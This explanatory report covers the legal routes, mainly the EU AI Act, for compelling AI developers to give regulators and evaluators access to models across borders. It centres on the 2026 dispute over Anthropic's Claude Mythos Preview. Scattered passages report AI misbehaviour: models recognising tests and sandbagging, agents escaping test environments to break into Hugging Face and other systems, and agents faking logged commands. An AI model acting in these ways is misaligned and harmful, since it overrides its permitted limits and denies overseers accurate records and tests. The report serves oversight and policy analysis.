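# Legal powers to compel AI developers to give access to models and information across borders

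## What compelled access is and why borders limit it

Compelled access is access to an AI model, or to its developer's records, staff or premises, that the law obliges the developer or a state to give, with a penalty or some other consequence for refusal. A developer is a firm that trains an AI model. The firms with the most capable models are in a handful of countries, above all the United States, while people use those models, and could be harmed by them, almost everywhere. A government that wants to examine a model therefore often has no inspectors, courts or police where the developer keeps it. Most of the legal tools for doing so come from older fields, such as nuclear and chemical inspection and the supervision of finance. The European Union's AI Act, a large recent statute, deals with AI itself.

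### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but first let a limited group use it under a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their own systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* reports that the group included about 40 vetted US companies and some government bodies.

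The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was one of the few organisations outside the United States to get access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended one.

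The European Commission, the EU's executive, had no comparable access. Its officials had met Anthropic and heard technical details about the model's hacking abilities, the economy commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis said on 4 May, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission is in contact with American artificial intelligence company Anthropic*. On 6 May Anthropic did not attend a European Parliament hearing on the subject, citing short notice. By 11 May the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with the company and still had no access, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters. When a journalist at that briefing asked whether the Commission had requested access, Regnier avoided the question, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. He also said that Anthropic's rival OpenAI had just volunteered its own cybersecurity model.

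In May, the Commission could not compel Anthropic to give it access to Mythos, because its enforcement powers under the AI Act had not yet started. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, meaning models able to do many different tasks, have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the powers to enforce those duties began on 2 August 2026. Until then, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the Act, could engage with developers informally but could not compel them, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Regnier said that once the powers started in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos, as LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission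 access to new model*.

Anthropic offered the EU access to its Mythos model before the EU had the power to compel it. Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials were due to meet Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May, while Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* dates the meeting to the 29th. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June. The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure, since a hacking model is dangerous if handled carelessly, and a US export-control directive in June then delayed the process. On 1 July the Commission conceded that the invitation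 had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA began testing only in September, on a later version, Mythos 5.

The episode does not prove that the approaching powers worked. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether pressure produced the agreement or whether it would have come anyway. Anthropic made its offer two months before it faced any penalty, so it could equally have been getting ahead of the law or widening its circle of testers at its own pace.

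### What a developer holds

A request to "see the model" can mean several things. It may refer to the model weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The request may also refer to the code that trains the model, runs it, and filters what users can do with it. It could also cover records of the data and computing power used in training, or the results of the developer's own tests, including unfavorable ones it may never publish. Finally, it could cover logs of what the model did for customers and inside the company.

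These forms of access differ greatly in how easily a foreign authority can use them. API access means sending inputs to a model and receiving outputs without seeing its weights or inner workings, so a tester in London or Athens can work on a model that stays in California. Documents and weights are also easy to send abroad as files, but developers guard weights because a thief could use a stolen copy without any of the developer's safeguards. Borders limit access most when an authority wants to question engineers or check that the records it received are complete, because it may need to be physically present.

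### Voluntary and compelled access

The British institute "was given early access", according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, and no British statute obliged Anthropic to give it. This voluntary access was better than anything the EU had in April 2026, because it was quick, the institute could run its own tests, and the public learned the results.

The drawback of voluntary access is that the developer picks the examiner. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher interviewed in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026), suggested that Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers while keeping the risk of leaks low, and that the AI Office was "an unknown quantity" next to a British institute with a track record. This is a sensible security policy but a poor basis for regulation, because a regulator that has never had access cannot build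 the record that would earn it access, and a firm is even less likely to admit a regulator it expects to be troublesome.

A developer can stop giving access that it provides voluntarily. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports, citing a single unnamed insider, that the British institute did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1. If that is right, even the most favoured foreign tester was without the latest version within months and had no legal ground to complain.

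Compulsion changes a developer's options more than its daily routine. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that from August requests for information and, where necessary, access to models "will become mandatory". Yet the Commission still describes informal technical talks as its first tool of choice, and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Much of the access that a regulator with compulsory powers obtains will therefore look voluntary from outside, and whether it was depends on what would have happened if the developer had refused.

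### Home state and market state

Two kinds of country can claim legal authority over a developer. The home state is the country where the developer is based, and its law governs the developer for that reason. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the home state is the United States. A market state is a country where the developer's model is offered to users.

A developer's home state has more power over it than other states do. Its courts can summon staff, its police can search offices, and it can forbid the developer to cooperate with anyone else. The Commission encountered the last of these powers early. A person familiar with the May talks said that any final decision on European access would likely need US government approval, according to the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*, and Schaefer reported that Washington had so far opposed wider access on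 security grounds. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, objected that Europe could not claim strategic autonomy if Washington decided which models it could see.

A market state's leverage comes from the developer's desire for customers there. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told the Parliament on 6 May that once the enforcement rules took effect, Anthropic would be subject to her office's jurisdiction in order to operate in the EU. This gives the EU strong leverage over a firm that earns much of its revenue in Europe, but less when the firm keeps a model off the European market, as was nearly the case with Mythos Preview.

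This probably explains the claim in The Next Web's report of 1 June that the AI Act "has no mechanism to compel" an American company to share its strongest model with European regulators. Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because the Commission lists requesting access to a model for evaluation among its powers, and the Act applies to developers wherever they are established. But the Act covers models that a developer places on the EU market, and it is unclear whether offering a preview to a few dozen chosen organisations, most of them American, counts as placing a model on that market. The Commission does not address this in its account of its powers.

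### Treaties bind states

States can write a treaty that lets inspectors visit any developer anywhere, and they have made similar agreements for other dangerous technologies. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members have renounced chemical weapons and accepted inspections.

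Treaties are agreements between states, so companies are not parties to them. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a treaty in force binds its parties and creates no obligations for other states without their consent. Suppose the United States ratified a treaty that promised international inspectors entry to AI data centres. If Anthropic then turned the inspectors away, the United States would be in breach of the treaty, but Anthropic would be breaking the law only if American law required it to let them in.

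Some constitutions let courts apply certain treaty provisions directly. Even there, the provisions take effect through national law, and a duty on a private firm with a penalty attached nearly always needs its own statute. The EU is the main exception. Its member states agreed by treaty to create a body whose regulations bind firms directly in all of them, so the AI Office can write to a developer without going through a national government. The exception ends at the Union's outer border, and no American authority has to treat a Commission decision as an order.

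### A state may write rules about conduct abroad, but may not enforce them there

The second legal fact concerns what one state may do about events in another, and its classic statement is the *Lotus* judgment of 1927. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck the Turkish coal ship *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer who had been on watch, tried him and sentenced him to 80 days in prison. France argued that Turkey had no right to try a Frenchman for what he did on a French ship outside Turkish waters.

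The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, sided with Turkey on its president's casting vote after the judges split six to six. It reasoned that, unless a rule permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". This limits where a state may enforce its laws, but the court left states wide discretion to apply those laws, on their own territory, to things that happened elsewhere. Turkey had stayed within the limit on enforcement because it arrested the officer in a Turkish port.

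The generous half of the judgment has lost support. A 1958 convention reversed the result for ship collisions, leaving prosecution to the ship's flag state or the officer's own country, and many international lawyers now think that a state needs some genuine connection to conduct abroad before it may regulate it. Offering a product to people in a country is a very strong connection, so this change does little to weaken a market state's claim over an AI developer. The restrictive half of the judgment is still essentially unchallenged.

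In the Mythos dispute, this rule means that the EU may require a Californian firm that sells in Europe to answer questions about its model. It may fine the firm for refusing, collect the money from assets in Europe, and bar the model from European customers. It may not send officials into the firm's San Francisco offices to copy files. The Commission staff who travelled there in May went as visitors, as they would have even if the August powers had already been in force. Lawyers disagree about some cases in between, such as when a regulator emails an office abroad a binding demand for data on servers in a third country.

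A foreign authority is left with few ways to gain access. The developer's home state can consent, either in advance by treaty or case by case. The home state's authorities can also use their own powers and share what they find. Or the foreign authority can put pressure on the developer from within its own territory and hope that the developer agrees to give access.

### Five questions for any mechanism

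These routes look very different on paper, and a few questions make them comparable.

- Whom does the mechanism bind: a firm, a state, or a state that must then bind its firms? In May 2026 nothing bound Anthropic to let the Commission test Mythos.
- What must they open? "Access" is a loose word. ENISA may use Mythos 5 for defensive purposes only and does not have version 5.1, and neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of the model, with which safeguards, the agency is testing.
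- How fast does it work? ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. Mythos took five months from the first announcement. For a technology in which a developer can replace a model before an outside test of it has begun, slow access may amount to access to the wrong model.
- Who can block it? The developer is the obvious candidate. The home state can do it too, and so may a court.
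- What follows refusal? In spring 2026 the answer was some angry speeches in the European Parliament. Since 2 August it has been a possible fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover and, in what Sioli called extreme cases, limits on the model's availability in Europe. Under a treaty the consequence falls first on the state, and other governments have to decide whether they care enough to impose one.

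## What a developer can be asked to open to evaluators

An evaluator can work from a report that the developer wrote, a complete copy of the model, or something in between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes this range in terms borrowed from software testing. Black-box access is what an API allows. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including the weights, and grey-box access covers part of it. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. EU law separately lists what the Commission may demand.

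The paper argued that auditors who can only query a model will miss serious faults, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. As far as the public knew in January 2024, outside audits of the leading commercial models had relied on queries and a few summary documents. Researchers have since compared levels of access directly and found that deeper access usually helped, but how much depended heavily on what the evaluator wanted to know.

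### Documents and test reports

Documents let an evaluator check whether a developer's conclusions follow from its own evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked this for the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI speeding up AI research. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the sample in a survey of model use was too small, and the questions too coarse, to show much about overall risk.

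Evaluators cannot establish that a document is true or complete just by reading it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that internal auditors with restricted access can judge what a company's policies are meant to do, but not whether they work. METR's reviewers had very different access when they reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version of the report alone and called the result "relatively lightweight". For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers also received extensive non-public data. They agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but thought its July models had plausibly already crossed the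 company's early warning threshold. The reviews covered different subjects, so comparing them does not cleanly show what the extra data added.

A developer's own test results need particular care because the firm may report only tests it ran with safeguards on. Those results make the model look less dangerous than it would be in the hands of someone who bypassed the safeguards. Full transcripts would show whether safeguards were on. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a weaker substitute that METR once accepted, a statement from OpenAI that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Such a statement is more trustworthy when false ones carry a legal penalty.

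### Querying the model

API access lets evaluators choose and repeat their own questions, and they no longer depend on the developer's account of the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this access as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, and that black-box access avoids some of the risks of deeper access.

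That guarantee now looks too strong, because models can often tell a test from real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, could recognise tests of its good behaviour and often identified their exact purpose. In a later case, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the evaluator considered its tests unreliable.

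It is less clear how much test recognition distorts results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding from the same year that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. But an evaluator who sees only outputs cannot easily detect a model that recognises a test and does not say so.

Ordinary API access can also obscure what a model is able to do, because developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them. If such a model fails to explain how to make a pathogen, the evaluator cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or the safeguards blocked the answer. Developers can remove much of this ambiguity by offering a "helpful-only" model, which has had no training to refuse, and turning off the filters. Charnock and colleagues still class this as black-box access,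 since the evaluator sees nothing of the model's inner workings. Testing this version gives a better estimate of the most the model can do, and comparing it with the public version shows how much the safeguards achieve. The evaluator will still miss abilities that the prompts fail to draw out.

Testing without safeguards is also dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI disabled some safeguards to measure its models' hacking ability in an isolated environment. The models got out of that environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

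### Fine-tuning, activations and weights

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on new examples, can recover an ability that the model conceals during tests. This concealment is known as sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tested this, run by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and gave three others harmless quirks, such as using double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

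The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are small programs that look for signs of deception inside the model. It classified one of the five models correctly, missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. After 80 more hours and with permission to fine-tune, it classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than chance.

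Fine-tuning was much better at recovering hidden abilities than at identifying which models were sandbagging. A single correct worked example from the test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it also improved some of the harmless models, so it was a poor detector. This is still a strong result for a regulator that mainly wants to know what a model can do. The researchers caution that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that hide their abilities on their own, and that they had only one team of testers and a handful of models.

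Activations are the numbers that pass through a model's layers while it processes an input. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much activations help an evaluator spot lies. They trained small probes to tell lies from honest replies by four large language models, and scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without activations, a probe trained on 3,000 transcripts scored 0.90 on average. With one layer of activations, a probe scored 0.92 when trained on only 100 transcripts and 0.98 when trained on 3,000. Further layers added 0.01 or less each, so a developer could give an evaluator nearly all the benefit by opening one layer.

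The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they had not seen in training. Their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie it fell to about the level of guessing. Access to activations made little difference in measuring whether a classifier treats two groups of people differently, and more queries helped far more. An evaluator testing for discrimination may therefore not need a developer's most sensitive material.

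Access to activations may also help evaluators test models that recognise when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that all the models it studied distinguish internally, at some layers, between a test and real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when tested. After they adjusted its activations, it behaved during the test as it did with real users. A model that developed this behaviour without being deliberately trained to may be harder to correct.

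An evaluator with its own copy of the weights can do all of this without the developer watching, and can repeat a test on the same model a year later. Copying the weights was the only item on Casper and colleagues' list of techniques that supervised white-box access could not offer, so a copy adds independence more than new tests. The copy leaves out the filters, tools and instructions that surround the model in use, which can change the model's performance considerably. It also does not reveal how the developer trained the model.

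### Training records, logs and staff

Training records show whether dangerous material went into a model and how well the developer filtered it out. They may also help evaluators find hidden objectives. In a 2025 experiment, researchers hid an objective in a model and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (2026). Goyal and colleagues add that access to the weights and training data led to the discovery, while the team with only API access failed. Because the successful approach involved both, the experiment does not show how much the data helped apart from the weights.

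*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also recommends that auditors see computing records, incident reports, meeting notes and decision records. Computing logs can reveal a large training run that the developer never mentioned, which testing a known model could not do. Logs of internal use may begin long before any customer had the model.

The most detailed public example of evaluators working with such logs comes from the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, where they read about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. The interviews helped them understand how OpenAI had put the data together, which the files alone did not explain.

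OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI ran a broader search and added most of the rest. To check whether anything important was still missing, the investigators drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that their set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

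METR's evaluators could not search OpenAI's systems directly or query the main model involved, which OpenAI had also made unavailable to its own researchers. The agreement limited them to seven questions and to dates that OpenAI chose, which excluded related behaviour going back to May. The logs were also not fully reliable, because the agents had faked some of the recorded commands in about 7% of the transcripts. These fakes were small and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out more convincing ones.

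### What developers fear

A developer that hands over its weights cannot take them back. Each copy given to an evaluator is another that could be stolen, and a small institute is unlikely to be as secure as a large AI company. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of leaks, theft and sabotage, and of damage to business and national security. ENISA's security was one of the points to settle in the talks over Mythos.

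Trade secrets can leak even when access is much narrower. An outsider can work out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it gives to possible next words. Even plain queries can yield some of the training data, or enough answers to train an imitation. An evaluator who examines a model's filters learns how to get past them. Evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. If the evaluator is a foreign government, a developer may also worry about which other agencies will see its files.

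Some of these fears are convenient for developers. Casper and colleagues note that when Google lobbied the EU on the draft AI Act in 2021, it claimed without evidence that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than accessing its source code.

### Safeguards and the evidence they cost

The weights can stay on the developer's servers while the evaluator runs tests on them remotely. This rules out almost no techniques, since the evaluator can still fine-tune the model and study its activations. But the evaluator must trust that the server runs the right model and returns its true answers. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that cheats by sending back the model's answer to a different question. Probes given only the final answer did no better than guessing, however many queries they used. Detection improved as probes were given more of the model's inner workings. The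 models in this test were tiny, so the scores are weak evidence about a system like Mythos, but faking many layers of activations is plausibly harder than faking a single answer. Specialised hardware called a secure enclave could protect both sides' secrets, though current versions are slow on large computations and need all parties online at once.

Working on the developer's premises makes theft harder and lets evaluators question staff. In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). But evaluators who work this way depend on the host for data, equipment and computing power. At OpenAI, METR's investigators analysed the transcripts with an OpenAI model that had taken part in the misconduct under investigation, and they could not rule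 out that it had misled them. The host can also learn what evaluators suspect by recording which files they open.

A secure reading room protects documents in a similar way. Because the evidence stays in the room, a second team cannot check the first team's work unless the developer admits that team too. Vetting evaluators reduces the risk of leaks, but it takes time and shrinks the pool of experts, and if the developer does the vetting, it can keep out its critics.

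Limits on how evaluators use their access reduce the evidence more directly. An evaluator with access only to the files it asked for will not find a problem it did not know about. Caps on the number of queries can leave too few results for reliable statistics. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that accompanies the AI Act, calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

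Developers also restrict what evaluators may publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Inspectors at nuclear and chemical sites accept a similar arrangement, called managed access, which lets the inspected side protect unrelated secrets. A regulator that has seen the full evidence can still act on it when little is published, but a foreign government that receives only the public version has to rely on the evaluator's judgment.

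## How the EU AI Office demands documents and model access

*Article 88* of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. A national regulator that wants one of these models examined has to ask the Commission to use its powers. A developer, which the Act calls a "provider", therefore deals with one EU regulator under these rules instead of 27.

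The Commission can hold talks with a developer, demand information, evaluate the model, order changes or a withdrawal, and impose a fine. It does not have to take every step, so it can, for example, fine a developer for ignoring a request for information without asking to see the model. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the EU market before August 2025 comply, so in practice the office is dealing mainly with newer models.

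### Talks and requests for information

The AI Office has held compliance talks with developers since August 2025, and the Commission expected to intensify them once its powers began. The Act also allows, but does not require, the office to open a "structured dialogue" before the Commission requests information, access or changes to a model, so a developer cannot insist on one.

Under *Article 91*, the Commission can demand the documentation that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer complies. It can do this on its own initiative, or for its scientific panel if the panel shows that it needs the information for its work. The panel is a group of 60 outside experts (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). Firms that build products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office about the model's developer, and a complaint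 may also lead to a request.

The request goes to the developer or its authorised representative in the EU. It must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they send. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed rules for these procedures, sets no standard deadline. The European Commission chooses one and may extend it if the developer asks in time and gives good reasons.

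The consequences of not answering a request are less clear. The Act allows a fine for failing to comply with a request. But the Commission headed its first letters "Simple request for information", and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August that the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a second one, after which the developer risks a fine for not replying. Similarly, under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, a simple request carries a fine only for bad answers, while a request made by formal decision also carries one for not replying. If the AI Office follows the same practice, a developer can ignore the first letter and risk little more than the Commission's goodwill.

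### Evaluations and model access

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the information it has requested is not enough to judge compliance. The office may also evaluate one of the most capable models, without requesting information first, to investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harms such as those from cyberattacks or loss of human control. The Act mentions an alert from the scientific panel as a particular reason to investigate, but the office can start without one.

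The office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. The Board cannot veto an evaluation, but consulting it may take time. It met on 18 November and does not expect to meet again until early March (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Act does not say how the consultation should work, so the office can presumably write to the members between meetings.

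The Commission then sends the request for access to the developer or its representative. Article 92 mentions access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under its implementing regulation, the Commission must adopt a decision that names the technical means, components, conditions and time limit. It may also set minimum standards for speed and capacity, so that a developer cannot comply by offering a connection too slow for serious testing.

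The decision may cover the model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may include every level of access the developer gives its own employees. This is enough for nearly all the techniques outside evaluators use, including fine-tuning and reading activations. Developers must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. Tight caps on queries would probably break this rule, and filters that hide what the model can do might too.

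The Commission may require the developer to switch off any logging that could track what the Commission does with the model, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the developer could work out what the evaluators suspect from the tests they run. But developers also use logs to detect theft, so switching them off while outsiders have access to the weights removes one of the main protections. The regulation does not explain how the Commission would check that logging is off.

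The Commission can appoint independent experts to test models, chosen through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement, or directly from the scientific panel. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically exclude an expert, which matters because many of the people who know how to test these models learned by working with developers. METR, for instance, had employee-level access at Anthropic in October 2026, so the Commission would have to consider that relationship before appointing it.

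Experts must keep what they learn confidential and have adequate security. The developer may object to an expert in writing, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

A developer can challenge an access decision in the EU's courts. The challenge does not automatically suspend the decision, but the court can order a suspension if the developer shows an urgent need for one. The courts are therefore the main bodies inside the EU that could block access once the Commission has decided to require it.

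### Orders to change or withdraw a model

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its basic duties, such as keeping documentation and, if it is based outside the EU, appointing a representative. It can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, subject only to the article's general condition that the measure be necessary and appropriate.

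Model access therefore matters for more than gathering evidence, because the Commission must evaluate a dangerous model before it can order the developer to fix it under this article. On the wording alone, the Commission could order the model off the market more easily than it could order better safeguards, although a court would probably reject a withdrawal order if a less severe measure would have worked.

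The Commission can avoid this problem through a structured dialogue. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases in which firms promise to change their behaviour and the Commission closes the case without finding that they broke the law. If the developer breaks its promise, the Commission can reopen proceedings.

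Developers also have a right to be heard. According to the recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, they have the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, unless the AI Act gives them more specific ones. These rights normally include at least ten working days to respond before an authority takes a measure, except in urgent cases.

In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission impose interim measures, such as ordering a developer to keep a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and the developer must appear at first sight to have broken the Act. Refusing access might satisfy the second condition, but the Commission would still need evidence of the risk, which it may have sought access to find. A developer could also argue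 that the Commission had no authority to create this power, because the Act let it adopt only "detailed arrangements" and "procedural safeguards" for these proceedings. The courts have not yet decided this.

### Fines

Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models, fails to comply with a request for information or gives a misleading answer, fails to carry out a measure under Article 93, or refuses access to a model. The maximum fine in each case is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

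Christoph mistakenly gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access. Those figures come from Article 99, which covers incorrect information given to national authorities and the bodies that certify AI systems. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) also puts the limit on the Commission's fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of turnover or €15 million. A developer that refuses to open its model therefore risks as large a fine as one that breaks the Act's safety rules.

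The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine. The developer can see the documents the findings rely on and has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the rest of the file under confidentiality terms. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase any fine. The Commission generally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

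The cap depends on the previous year's turnover, so for a fast-growing firm it is less than 3% of current turnover. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €10 billion in 2025 and €30 billion in 2026, and refuses access in the autumn of 2026. If the Commission fines it that December, the cap is 3% of €10 billion, or €300 million, which is only 1% of its 2026 turnover. In general, if turnover grows by a factor of *g* in a year, the cap is 3% divided by *g* of current turnover.

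If the Commission waits until January 2027, the preceding financial year becomes 2026 and the cap rises to €900 million. This assumes that the relevant year is the one before the decision, as in EU competition law. Growth affects the cap much less for a large, established company. Christoph estimates that the cap for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. For any firm with a turnover below €500 million, the cap is €15 million, so a start-up with a powerful model and few customers could be fined well over 3% of its turnover.

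### Entering premises and daily penalties

The AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models do not let the Commission enter a developer's premises or charge a daily penalty until the developer complies. Article 101 lets the Commission impose only fines. It mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its list of factors for setting the amount, and the implementing regulation mentions such payments in its rules on time limits. These references look like leftovers from similar EU laws, and a court is unlikely to accept them as the basis for a periodic penalty.

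The DSA, which the Commission also enforces directly against the largest platforms, has both powers.

| | AI Act, general-purpose models | Digital Services Act, largest platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for breaking the main rules | 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 6% of annual turnover |
| Maximum fine for withholding information | The same | 1% of annual turnover |
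| Daily penalty for continued refusal | None | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Entry to premises | No | Yes |
| Questions to staff | Only through written requests to the firm | Interviews with consent, and questions during inspections |

The AI Act allows a larger single fine for refusing information, but the DSA puts more pressure on a firm that keeps refusing. For the developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the DSA's daily penalty could reach about €1.4 million. After 219 days the total would pass the AI Act's €300 million cap, and it would keep growing. Under the AI Act, the Commission can consider the length of a refusal when setting the fine, and it could presumably fine the developer again after a new request. Both are slower and less certain than a daily penalty.

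The lack of a power to enter premises matters less for American developers than it would for a European developer such as Mistral, because most of the American developers' engineers and computers are outside the EU, where the Commission could not carry out an inspection anyway. In practice, it matters more that the AI Office cannot compel engineers to answer questions, since METR relied on interviews at OpenAI.

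### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the office had not written to every developer, because it had already been in close contact with some of them. She did not name the recipients.

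The requests asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use of a model after its release. At the same time, the office formally asked more than 30 firms how they comply with EU copyright rules, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered the office's informal questions.

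Over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies volunteered documents about this, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites the broadcaster Euronews. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents during a developer's own testing.

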